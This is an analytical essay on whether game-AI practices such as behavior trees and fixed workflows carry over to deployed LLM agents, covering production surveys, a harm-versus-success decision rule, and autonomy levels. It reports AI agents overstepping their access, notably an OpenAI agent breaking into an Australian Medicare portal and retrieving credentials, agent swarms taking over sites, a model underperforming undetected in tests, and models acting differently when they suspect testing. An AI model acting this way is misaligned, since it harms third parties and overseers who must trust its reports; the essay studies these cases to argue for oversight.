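Companies that sell or rely on agents have a real task to succeed at, so their choices are a more direct guide than those of game studios. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied those choices between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They received 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of which described systems in use or being piloted. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots, which had anywhere from hundreds to millions of users.

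Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely. An insurance system, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step but can't change their order. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that agent ran in a sandbox, with strict checks on the resulting code.

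Pan and colleagues also asked how many steps a system runs before a person intervenes. Of the 60 deployed systems for which they had an answer, 68% ran at most ten steps and 47% ran fewer than five. Longer runs were more common when they included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams explore more autonomy early on and reduce it before release. But the figures would look the same if the more autonomous prototypes were never released.

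Other choices fit the same preference for simple systems that people can adjust:

- Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as they came, without further training. Teams said that training took a lot of work and had to be redone when a new model came out.
- In the survey, 79% of deployed systems had prompts that people wrote, sometimes with a model's help, and 9% used software that optimizes prompts automatically.
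- People checked the output of 74% of the systems. Another model judged the output of 52%, usually alongside a person.

The teams wanted control, and they wanted experts to be able to oversee the work. These reasons resemble the ones game developers gave. Limited computing power explains less here than in games. 66% of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the teams considered the cost of running a model negligible next to an expert's pay. This supports the argument's third premise, that control matters for agents too.

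Reliability was also the biggest difficulty. When respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first, and far fewer chose compliance or governance. Many of these systems have to be predictable to do their job. An insurer can't use a system that approves a treatment on one run and rejects it on the next, even if its average accuracy is high. To that extent, control helps an agent do its task, just as it helps an enemy in a game.

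But these figures measure what developers chose, which may not be what works best. Only 39% of respondents had compared their system with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or human workers, and that comparison wouldn't show whether a freer agent would do better. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. They relied on user feedback and on testing versions on different groups of users. A team could have picked a workflow because it worked better, was easier to explain to a manager, or copied an existing business process.

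Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and at events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They studied systems that had reached users, so they learned little about workflows that failed.

The choices also reflect the models of the time, since the interviewed teams mostly used ones like Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If the pattern in *HALO* is typical, a team that rightly chose a workflow for a 2025 model might choose differently a year later. Or it might keep the workflow out of habit, as studios may have done. Some teams kept old models running because the prompts and workflows they had built for them broke on newer ones.

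### How long agents can work alone

More recent evidence from coding suggests that the reasons for a ten-step limit may have weakened. The Vals AI leaderboard classes 42 of the 500 problems as taking one to four hours to solve. In the same minimal scaffold, GPT-5, a model from the period of Pan and colleagues' study, solved 26% of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98%. If teams kept runs short because agents lost their way on long tasks, they have good reason to test longer runs with the newer models.

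The agents on the leaderboard get no human help during a run. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol took about three minutes per problem, Claude Opus 5 nearly ten minutes, and GLM 5.3 Flash, a much cheaper model, a little over an hour. These times come from isolated tests, where a person loses nothing by waiting. They indicate how long an agent can usefully work alone, but users with real files and customers may well stop it sooner.

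Software can also check code unusually quickly. Pan and colleagues point out that coding agents can compile their code and run tests, whereas an insurance agent's mistakes may be discovered only later, through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval. A stronger model might need fewer fixed steps to do the insurance work well, but the insurer would still have trouble telling whether the work had been done well.

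## Mistakes cost little in games

A bad decision by a guard in a shooter gives the player a dull fight or an unintended laugh, but a bad decision by an AI agent handling insurance claims may leave a patient waiting weeks for treatment. People can use this difference to argue either for or against authoring agents' behavior as game studios do.

### From low stakes to high stakes

The argument for following game studios is that if they insist on control when a mistake does almost no harm, developers of AI agents should insist on it even more when a mistake can empty someone's bank account. This would support the third premise, that control matters at least as much for agents as for game characters.

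The reply is that studios wanted control to shape the player's experience, not to manage risk, so their choice is not evidence about how to manage risk.

Reasoning from a small case to a large one works only if the reason in the small case gets stronger as the stakes rise. Someone who locks a shed to keep thieves out has an even better reason to lock a bank, but not if they lock the shed only to stop its door from banging in the wind.

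Studios wanted predictable guards partly because players feel clever when they trick one, a reason that doesn't apply to an email agent. But Dill's developers also wanted control so they could find out why a character walked into a wall and stop it from happening again. Tracing and fixing mistakes matters more when mistakes do more harm, so the reply that the studios' choice has no bearing on risk goes too far.

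A bigger weakness in the argument from low stakes is that the studios' experience is poor evidence that authored behavior prevents rare mistakes. Playtesting finds the mistakes that people see in hours of ordinary play. A studio can release a game in which a guard freezes in one fight out of 10,000, but an agent that deletes a customer database in one task out of 10,000 may not be good enough to release.

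The failures of authored behavior also did little harm in games because the stakes were low. The boss monster that couldn't reach the players only made the fights boring. But in a situation its programmer didn't foresee, a workflow may send Alice's passport to a stranger. High stakes are a reason to choose whichever design does less damage, and we can't learn from games which one that is.

### A rule for choosing

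A developer can compare a freer agent with a more constrained one by weighing the extra successes against the extra harm. The freer agent is the better choice if

(s₁ − s₂) × V > (h₁ − h₂) × L

Here s₁ and s₂ are the success rates of the freer and the constrained agent, h₁ and h₂ are their rates of harm, V is the value of a success, and L is the loss from a harm.

Suppose the freer agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and the constrained one on 60%, and a success is worth $50. The freer agent causes harm in 0.1% of tasks and the constrained one in 0.01%. The left side is then 0.20 × $50 = $10 per task, and the right side is 0.0009 × L. The two are equal when

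L = $10 / 0.0009 ≈ $11,100

Over 10,000 tasks, the freer agent succeeds 2,000 more times, which is worth $100,000, but it causes harm about ten times instead of once. If each harm costs $2,000, the nine extra ones cost $18,000, and the freer agent comes out about $82,000 ahead. If each costs $50,000, they cost $450,000, and it comes out about $350,000 behind.

The break-even loss depends heavily on the difference between the two agents' success rates. If the constrained agent's success rate rose to 75%, the break-even loss would fall to about $2,800. On tasks where a workflow succeeds more often than an agent, as on the tax problems described earlier, the freer agent has no advantage to offset any extra harm.

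Developers could also add checks to the freer agent. Suppose these checks lower its success rate to 78% and its harm rate to 0.02%. It would then gain $9 more per task than the constrained agent and cause harm 0.01 percentage points more often, so the constrained agent would be the better choice only if the loss exceeded $90,000.

A studio gains little when a game's enemies win more often and loses little when they do something stupid, so both sides of the inequality are close to zero. Studios therefore chose mainly according to the experience they wanted players to have. The reply is right to the extent that their choice doesn't show how they would have traded success against serious harm.

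### Reloading, patching and the Medicare portal

If the game's AI makes a stupid decision that gets a player's ally killed, the player can reload a saved game to bring the ally back. The studio can later release a software update that prevents the AI from repeating the mistake.

Developers can undo an agent's mistakes in a sandbox by restoring a fresh copy of the files, much as a player reloads a saved game. Outside sandboxes, developers and victims often have only a patch, and they may not be able to use it for months.

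On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

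| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline |
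| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | The government announces it |

OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It sent the report to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. For 88 days after the break-in, the portal stayed online with a flaw that anyone else could have used.

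Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to notify people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's own systems had missed the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

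OpenAI later revised some of its early findings. In an email on September 10, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the company said in its September 28 apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that credentials had been retrieved. It still reported no evidence of access to patient records. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

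The damage seems to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics for researchers, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how much harm agents do, but better evidence that people may be slow to repair it. A player who sees an ally walk off a cliff reloads within seconds, whereas the people responsible for the agent and those responsible for the portal both missed the mistake for weeks.

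Services Australia took the portal offline and formed a team to fix its code, and the responsible minister asked the agency to move the data to a newer government site. The files had already been read, and none of these steps could reverse that. The same permission to "access files" may therefore allow both reversible harm, such as deleting a file that a developer can restore from a backup, and irreversible harm, such as revealing a secret.

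### Where the rule breaks down

The decision rule needs four rates and two amounts of money, and developers may not know the harm rates. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of causing no harm in 1,000 test tasks, and an agent with a rate of 0.01% has about a 90% chance. A clean result on 1,000 tasks therefore does little to distinguish the two agents in the example. To be 95% confident that an agent's harm rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 tasks without any harm, and the tasks would have to resemble the agent's real work.

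The developer also has to notice the harm. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back over what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. In the week before the October hearing, the company said its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 graphics processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. A smaller company that didn't do such a review might have missed a similar breach and recorded a harm rate of zero.

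A cautious approach is to use the highest harm rate consistent with the test results, which is about 0.3% after 1,000 tasks without harm. Using this rate for the freer agent and keeping the assumed 0.01% for the other lowers the break-even loss from $11,100 to about $3,400. This approach favors agents with long records, which is reasonable, but an old record can be a poor guide after a model upgrade.

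Irreversible harm is a different problem for the rule, which assumes that losses can be made good. If an agent's mistake closes a business, the loss includes everything the business would have earned later, and if a patient dies, no compensation can undo the death. Irreversibility also affects which agent a developer should try first. A developer who starts with the constrained agent misses some successes but can loosen it later, whereas tightening a freer agent won't bring back records it has already destroyed. When the harm rates are unknown and the harm is permanent, it makes sense to start with the constrained agent even if the rule slightly favors the other.

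The rule can also give the wrong answer when whoever applies it doesn't bear the full loss. Suppose each harm costs $50,000, and the company running the agent pays $5,000 of that while outsiders pay the rest. The freer agent earns the company an extra $10 per task and costs it an extra $4.50 in harm, so the company chooses it. But the total cost of the extra harm, including what outsiders pay, is $45 per task, which is more than the $10 gain.

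In the Medicare breach, OpenAI stood to gain from the research task, while Services Australia had to investigate, close the portal and repair it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, says the agent broke no current law and OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences. The company did pay for its own review and suffered some damage to its reputation. Fines or liability would make it take more account of the losses to others.

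An average doesn't show the risk of many copies failing together. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each do one task, with a harm rate of 0.1%. If they fail independently, about ten will cause harm, and rarely more than twenty. But if they all share a flaw triggered by one event that has a 0.1% chance of happening, usually none will cause harm and occasionally all 10,000 will. The expected number is ten in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer. Yet a bank that can refund ten customers may not be able to refund 10,000, and ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw.

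Copies of an agent can also act together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Fortune (2026) reports that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Every copy of a game also contains the same guard with the same bug, but one player's guard can't affect another player's saved game, and one patch fixes them all. A patch can fix every copy of an agent too, but only after someone has discovered the flaw.

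### The case against fully autonomous agents

These problems could support a stricter policy than weighing each case. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should rule out fully autonomous agents altogether. They worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into more than a year later.

They divide agents into five levels by how much the model controls.

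| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's path | The whole path |
| Router | Which written path to take | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what input | What the program does with tools |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, by default |

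Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently at every level.
2. As people give up control, fewer of these mistakes meet a human check, and mistakes in successive steps can compound.
3. At the first four levels, developers still control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.
4. An agent that writes and runs its own code may get around such limits in ways nobody foresaw.
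5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this, and agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

To support this, they collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that more autonomy increases the risk for nine of the values and brings both benefits and risks for the other five, which include efficiency and equity.

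The Medicare breach supports the fourth step. Albanese said the agent found a way around the portal's blocks. But it got in through a public reporting page, so a multi-step agent with only a tool for sending web requests might have done the same. If so, banning only the fifth level wouldn't have prevented the breach.

The method can show whether a risk rises or falls, but not by how much. Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, and the decision rule needs those numbers. Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit also looks weaker now than it did in early 2025. In the photonics tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its highest success rate when it could write its own simulation code.

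Part of the disagreement comes from how "fully autonomous" is defined. The five-level scale counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include most coding agents. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues describe the agents they argue against as ones that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a secure sandbox doesn't fit that description as long as it can't get out. The narrower definition is easier to defend because it permits useful coding agents and rules out only those that can escape the limits people set for them.

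### Replies to the case

Mitchell and colleagues discuss some arguments for full autonomy. Supporters say it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, will help with problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. That answer is fair unless the benefits require people to have no control at all, and none of these arguments shows that they do.

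A stronger reply is that agents can do harm by being too limited to help. This harm is easy to overlook because it rarely produces an incident report. If a constrained agent never finishes a patient's insurance request, the patient goes without treatment, but the agent's recorded harm rate stays at 0.01%.

The decision rule counts these cases as missed successes. At the example's success and harm rates, the constrained agent is the better choice only if a harm costs more than about 222 times what a success is worth. When a success is worth $50, that threshold is $11,100. If the agent stops cyberattacks that would each cost $100,000, the threshold is about $22 million.

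A defensive agent that waited for human approval at every step could easily act too late. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. Services Australia shut down the portal more than five days after OpenAI's email. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that help blind people on busy staircases, and such an agent could cause a fall by stopping to ask for permission.

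This reply works well against a demand that a person approve everything, but Mitchell and colleagues ask only that people set clear limits and be able to override an agent. A defensive agent could be free to disconnect an infected computer without waiting for approval, but unable to do anything else.

Human control may also achieve less than it appears to. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often skimmed their agents' work, and a person who approves everything adds delay but little safety. Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Their judgment was valuable, but it depended on a second source of information, which someone who sees only an agent's own summary doesn't have.

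### Grading autonomy by risk

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and users to widely adopt levels of autonomy so that they can tell what a system can do. They also call for reliable ways to override agents and for methods to verify that agents stay within their limits.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures who controls the program, which is only part of the risk. A router that approves or rejects a cancer treatment is at the second level, and a wrong choice could kill a patient. A coding agent working on a disposable copy of a game is at the fifth level but can do little damage as long as it stays inside its sandbox. They partly recognize this when they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, since that danger comes as much from access to the account as from the agent's level.

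A developer could instead grade each action by how large a loss it could cause, who would bear that loss, and whether anyone could undo the action. An agent might then edit a draft freely, issue refunds of up to $50 under a written rule, and wait for a person's approval before it pays a new recipient or deletes something with no backup. AgentSpec's rule about transfers outside the family already works this way on a small scale.

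The grades can still be wrong. The Medicare agent broke in by sending a request to a public statistics page, which looks like one of the safest things an agent can do. The contents of the request made it dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that actions that seem safe individually can be harmful together. Developers who grade actions therefore also need a way to find their mistakes quickly.

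Australia's response has concentrated on that problem. On November 10, 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, though it didn't release the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation was to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behavior and incidents in which agents break into computers. Albanese went further, saying companies would have to report them. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that the government plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and legislation in 2027. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed what its agent had done.

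## Which game-industry practices carry over

Games differ from most agents' work in who controls the world, whether the task has to succeed, and how much harm a mistake does. Only some of the studios' practices depend on those differences, so a developer can copy a single practice without accepting the whole argument for authored behavior, as long as the reason it works in games also holds for agents.

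### Authored structure around freer parts

Studios often design a structure by hand and leave some of the behavior within it to something less predictable. In EA's *Battlefield 6* experiment, a trained network moved the soldiers inside a hand-written behavior tree, and a *Halo 2* soldier picks his own spot within an area that a designer chose. For agents, the equivalent is a fixed structure that determines when a language model runs and what happens if it fails.

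Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, built such a structure for simulated household tasks. Each agent in it has one subgoal. An agent can act, write out its reasoning, or divide its subgoal among new agents. If it divides the subgoal, it has to pick one of three rules for running the new agents:

- A sequence runs them in order and fails as soon as one of them fails.
- A fallback runs them in order and succeeds as soon as one of them succeeds.
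- A parallel node runs all of them, one after another, and goes by majority vote.

In one test task, the system had to make sure that there was a wine and a juice on the coffee table. It split the task into two subgoals under a parallel node and used fallbacks to search several rooms. The wine's half of the tree works roughly as follows (the steps below the two subgoals are simplified for illustration):

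1. The top agent creates a parallel node with two agents, one to move the wine and one to move the juice.
2. The wine agent creates a sequence, which is to find and pick up the wine and then put it on the table.
3. The agent that has to find the wine creates a fallback, with one agent to search the kitchen and another to search the bedroom.
4. The kitchen agent finds no wine and reports failure, so the fallback starts the bedroom agent.
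5. The bedroom agent picks up the wine and reports success. The fallback succeeds, and the sequence starts the agent that puts the wine on the table.

If neither room had contained wine, the fallback would have failed and stopped the sequence, so no agent would have tried to put down a bottle it didn't have. The researchers compared the system with ReAct, a common design in which one agent keeps the whole task in a single growing text. ReAct never got beyond the kitchen on this task.

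The table shows how many of 100 test tasks each design completed with the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Memory available | ReAct | ReAcTree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 31% |
| Examples from earlier successful runs | 26% | 48% |
| Those examples and a record of where objects are | 31% | 61% |

Adding fallbacks to sequences raised the share of tasks the tree completed from 46% to 61%. Adding parallel nodes as well brought no further improvement with this model.

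The tree was slower than ReAct, averaging 199 seconds against 109 with a 70-billion-parameter model on 19 tasks that every tested setup completed. With a small model and no memory, it also completed fewer tasks, 2% against ReAct's 7%. The researchers examined 39 failures of the best setup and traced only four to a bad division of the task. Most of the others came from poor searching, confusion about objects, or vague instructions, which a better tree wouldn't necessarily fix.

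These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the photonics tests described earlier suggest that stronger models gain less from fixed steps. People also wrote only the three rules and the basic actions for each tree, and the model did the rest. The results therefore support writing rules for how agents combine, which is a smaller commitment than writing their plans. Even a short rule can be wrong for a task. Under the majority vote, an agent sent to fetch three drinks could report success with two, though a developer can spot this by reading the rule.

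### When a model writes the behavior tree

*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes PORTAL, a system from the game company Tencent that uses a language model to write characters' behavior trees before a match. People supply the nodes, which include tests, such as whether an enemy is in view, and actions, such as shooting. The language model arranges them into a tree. One simple tree makes a character shoot at an enemy if one is in view and otherwise move toward an enemy's location. Small neural networks carry out some of the actions. The language model doesn't run during play, so its slowness doesn't matter.

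The software tries many trees, keeps those that score best on a measure such as the time between kills, and gives the model a description of the results so it can revise the trees. A designer can also request a change in plain language and get a new tree within minutes. Xu and colleagues report that the trees work across thousands of player-made shooters, but they show only selected games and don't compare the scores with those of other methods. Their results are better evidence that a model can write working trees than that the trees are good.

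Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, tested a similar division of labor on robots. A developer who knows the robot writes a contract that lists its skills, the inputs each skill accepts, the permitted kinds of parent node and, optionally, templates for common tasks. A user types a command, and a language model writes a behavior tree for it. Software then rejects any tree that goes outside the contract and sends the model an error message so it can try again.

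The simulated robot completed 56 of 60 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no templates. It completed 30 with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model. The software eventually accepted 55 of Gemma's trees, so 25 of them followed every rule in the contract but still failed.

The researchers also made ten requests for which the robot had no suitable skill. The system declined only five to seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. When asked to call an elevator, for example, it could build a valid tree from the driving and waiting skills. The software would not reject this tree, because it checks whether the robot can run a tree, not whether the tree does what the user asked.

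The authorship of such a tree is less clear. The developer wrote the options, the user supplied the goal, and the model chose the order and priorities. Plans in *F.E.A.R.* arose similarly, but people had written the costs that determined the order.

A finished tree has an advantage over an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, because a person can read the whole tree before it runs and compare versions line by line after a revision. This helps only if someone reads the tree, and Salfity and colleagues leave inspection by an operator to future work. PORTAL's automatic search selects trees by their scores, which brings back the problem of proxy objectives.

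A developer who reads a behavior tree, edits it and takes responsibility for it has a good claim to be its author, even if a model wrote the first draft. If the only check is software that validates the tree's form, the behavior is still constrained and inspectable, but no person has authored its priorities. Letting a model write trees is therefore a reasonable way to save labor, as long as someone reviews any that could do serious damage.

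### Checks that always run

A developer can also let agents choose how to do the work and fix in advance only the point at which it is checked. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for writing programs that predict how materials such as rubber and brain tissue respond to stretching. One agent, the Creator, writes the program, which must then go to another agent, the Inspector. The Inspector checks it against nine physical constraints, such as the rule that the material must not create energy, and sends it back if it violates any of them.

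The researchers then tested the approved programs numerically on a wide range of deformations. The table shows how many passed.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Creator and Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Creator and Inspector with optional numerical checks | 93% | 83% |

About one in ten of Opus's unchecked programs was physically invalid, which is why the researchers didn't let the Creator decide whether its work needed inspection. With Kimi, more than half were invalid. Each setup produced about 120 approved programs, so Opus's gain from the Inspector was only about six programs. The Opus Inspector also raised many false alarms. When it couldn't run numerical checks, 97% of the flagged programs that the researchers tested were valid.

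The study supports having an inspection but doesn't directly test the fixed order, because no setup let the Creator choose when to call the Inspector. The last row provides some indirect evidence. In that setup, the Inspector could run the numerical checks, with instructions to do so only when unsure. Opus was sometimes confident when it was wrong, so it skipped a check it needed. Kimi tended to run either all the checks or none. Ordinary code could have run every check every time, but the researchers wanted to measure the models' judgment.

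Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose putting a layer of such code between agents and an entire facility in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. Most of them work at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. In their design, an agent chooses a tested routine and supplies its inputs, and ordinary code checks the limits and permissions before carrying out the steps. To take an image, for instance, the agent calls one routine with a location instead of moving the motors and operating the shutter itself. The design doesn't treat the agent's claim to have finished a task as proof, or let it take a new action because it remembers an earlier approval.

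A smaller tool at the facility already works partly this way. The software that controls an instrument allows only one operation that changes something at a time. An agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the software blocks it from moving the motor. The software can't detect a person moving the same motor through another program, so it doesn't prevent that conflict. The facility-wide layer is still a proposal, and Du and colleagues report no measurements of how well it would work.

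The best-supported practice that carries over is authoring a structure around parts where the agent has more freedom. A strong model may need only a rule for what to do after a failure and a check that always runs, while a weaker one may need more of its steps fixed in advance.

### Labeled exceptions

Isla expected his programmers to break their own rules. A behavior in *Halo 2* was supposed to act only after the program had chosen it, but an impulse could skip this step, for example to write to a log or make a character utter a sound. Isla accepted that some of these were hacks. He wanted to contain them, so each one needed a label and an entry in a single global list, which made the team unlikely to forget it.

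Agents accumulate exceptions too. A company might let its refund agent exceed the usual limit for one large customer, or give a coding agent a full command line for a weekend. Du and colleagues recommend something close to Isla's rule: agents should normally use high-level routines, and direct access to devices should remain available as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup, clearly presented as an exception.

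There seems to be no study of whether listing exceptions makes agents safer, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A forgotten permission might let an agent keep paying large refunds for years, which is more serious than a forgotten hack in *Halo 2* that might make a soldier shout at the wrong moment. Keeping a list would take little work compared with the harm it might prevent. The list could give the reason for each exception, the person responsible and an end date, and software could withdraw the permission on that date.

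An exception written as an impulse runs only at its place in the behavior tree, but one added to a prompt, such as "ignore the limit for this customer," may also affect decisions about other customers. A rule in code that applies only to that customer's account is safer.

A list can contain only the exceptions that people know about. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that their test environment was connected to the internet, so no one would have listed the connection. Developers should adopt the practice because it takes little effort, but they still need to test the agent's limits.

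### Varying something that already works

Bungie usually created a new kind of character by adding to a tree that already worked. The grunts, which are cowardly aliens, got many extra impulses to retreat, and the human marines got behaviors for coordinating with each other. Characters inherited their numerical settings in a similar way. But Isla writes that this was impractical for the flood swarm, whose needs were so different from those of ordinary characters that it got an entirely separate tree.

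The templates in Salfity and colleagues' contracts are a close counterpart. One template tries each possible location in turn and picks up the object if it is there. With templates, Gemma's score in simulation rose from 30 to 50 out of 60 tasks. On the 12 tasks that involved finding an object and putting it somewhere, its score rose from zero to seven. Sonnet already scored 56 out of 60 without templates and rose to 58 with them.

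Both models did slightly better without the templates for the physical robot. The researchers suggest that those templates suited the robot's skills less well. Like the flood swarm, this result is a reason to check that a base fits before building on it.

*ReAcTree* supports the same conclusion. Its examples of earlier successful runs raised the share of tasks a small model completed from 2% to 18%. Without them, the model got one fixed example from a randomly chosen task, so part of the gain came from having examples that resembled the current subgoal.

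The practice carries over well, but a fault in the shared base affects every agent built on it. If a company builds 30 agents from the same prompt and tools, a mistake in the prompt affects all 30, and so does replacing the language model. Du and colleagues recommend that facilities keep numbered versions of their agents' procedures, have experts review changes, and be able to return to an earlier version. A team should also rerun each agent's tests after changing the base, since an edit that helps one variant can harm another.

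### Testing, fixing and testing again

Dill's cycle of testing a character, fixing the worst problems and testing again applies at least as much to agents, and part of it can run automatically. When the Opus Inspector flagged a problem in a program, the Creator's next version cleared the flag 90% of the time. But many of the flags were false alarms, so some of these repairs fixed nothing.

Developers of agents also have to judge carefully which problem is worst. In a game, it is usually one that players see often. Suppose an agent sends a clumsy reply in one task out of 20, which wastes a dollar of someone's time, and pays the wrong person in one task out of 10,000, which costs $20,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the clumsy replies would cost about $500 and the wrong payment about $20,000. In 1,000 test tasks, the developer would see about 50 clumsy replies but have only about a 10% chance of seeing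 a wrong payment. Fixing whatever looks worst in testing would therefore mean starting with the clumsy replies, so developers should deliberately look for rare, expensive mistakes.

Passing tests is also weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a game character. A studio's testers play the same levels that players will get, but an agent's tests are based on past or imagined tasks, and its real work changes. Suppose an agent never fails on familiar requests, but a new product introduces a different kind that makes up 10% of the total, and the agent fails on 20% of those. It will then fail on 2% of all requests, even though it passed every test.

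Repeated fixing also makes the tests less informative. If a team edits a prompt until the agent passes the same 200 cases, the prompt may fit those cases better than it fits the agent's actual work. A studio can safely tune a guard to the levels it tests because it sells those same levels. An agent's team needs to set aside some test cases and never use them to fix the prompt.

Another difference is that an agent may be able to tell it is being tested. A game guard runs the same code for a tester as for a player, but a language model responds to text, which can contain clues such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files. If the agent behaves differently when it takes a situation for a test, the results show only how it behaves in such situations.

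More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. An agent might never cause harm in tasks it classifies as tests, but cause harm in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real. It could then pass 30,000 recognizable tests in a row. The earlier calculation would put its harm rate below 0.01%, but the true rate in real work would be at least 100 times higher.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected, so the problem isn't purely hypothetical, though this is evidence that the model can underperform, not that it habitually does. The error can also run in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.7 in some cases reasoned that a real company must be part of the test, and an agent like it might behave better in real work, where it wouldn't have this excuse.

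Developers can make tests more like real work by replaying records of actual tasks, or by running the agent alongside employees while software records its proposed actions without carrying them out. They can then release it to a few customers with tight limits and watch what it does. Dill's cycle therefore carries over as a way to improve an agent, but passing a round of tests is weak evidence that the agent is ready, and the cycle has to continue after release.

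### Practices that should stay in games

Some practices, such as concealed cheating, work in games because the player wants an experience and doesn't rely on the character for anything else. In Dill's game *Kohan 2*, the computer opponent cheated in two ways. About every 30 seconds, it had a random chance to explore a place where the developers knew there was something good to find. It also tracked the enemy's rough strength in each area without scouting. Reviewers didn't notice either cheat, and many of the intelligent behaviors they praised were side effects of the cheating.

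Dill's rule is to cheat only if it improves the player's experience, and he warns that a cheat can spoil the experience if the player finds out. By that standard, the *Kohan 2* cheats succeeded. But the standard doesn't work for an agent, because its user needs to know how far to trust the result. A coding agent that finds the answer to a test and presents it as its own work may please the user, who then overestimates what it can do on the next problem.

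An agent may use information that its user can't see, such as a company database, provided that it is allowed to and the user can find out where the answer came from. Claude Opus 5 met the second condition when it disclosed that it had read the reference solution.

Explanations that only have to look convincing should also stay in games. According to Dill, players invent reasons for a character's behavior that are often much more complex than the real ones, and developers encourage this with spoken lines and icons. In *Creatures*, a game about raising artificial animals, a "puzzled" icon appeared when a creature changed its mind, so that the change looked deliberate and not like a bug. Believing the icon does a player no harm, but a manager who believes an agent's invented reason for rejecting an insurance claim may reject other claims on the same grounds.

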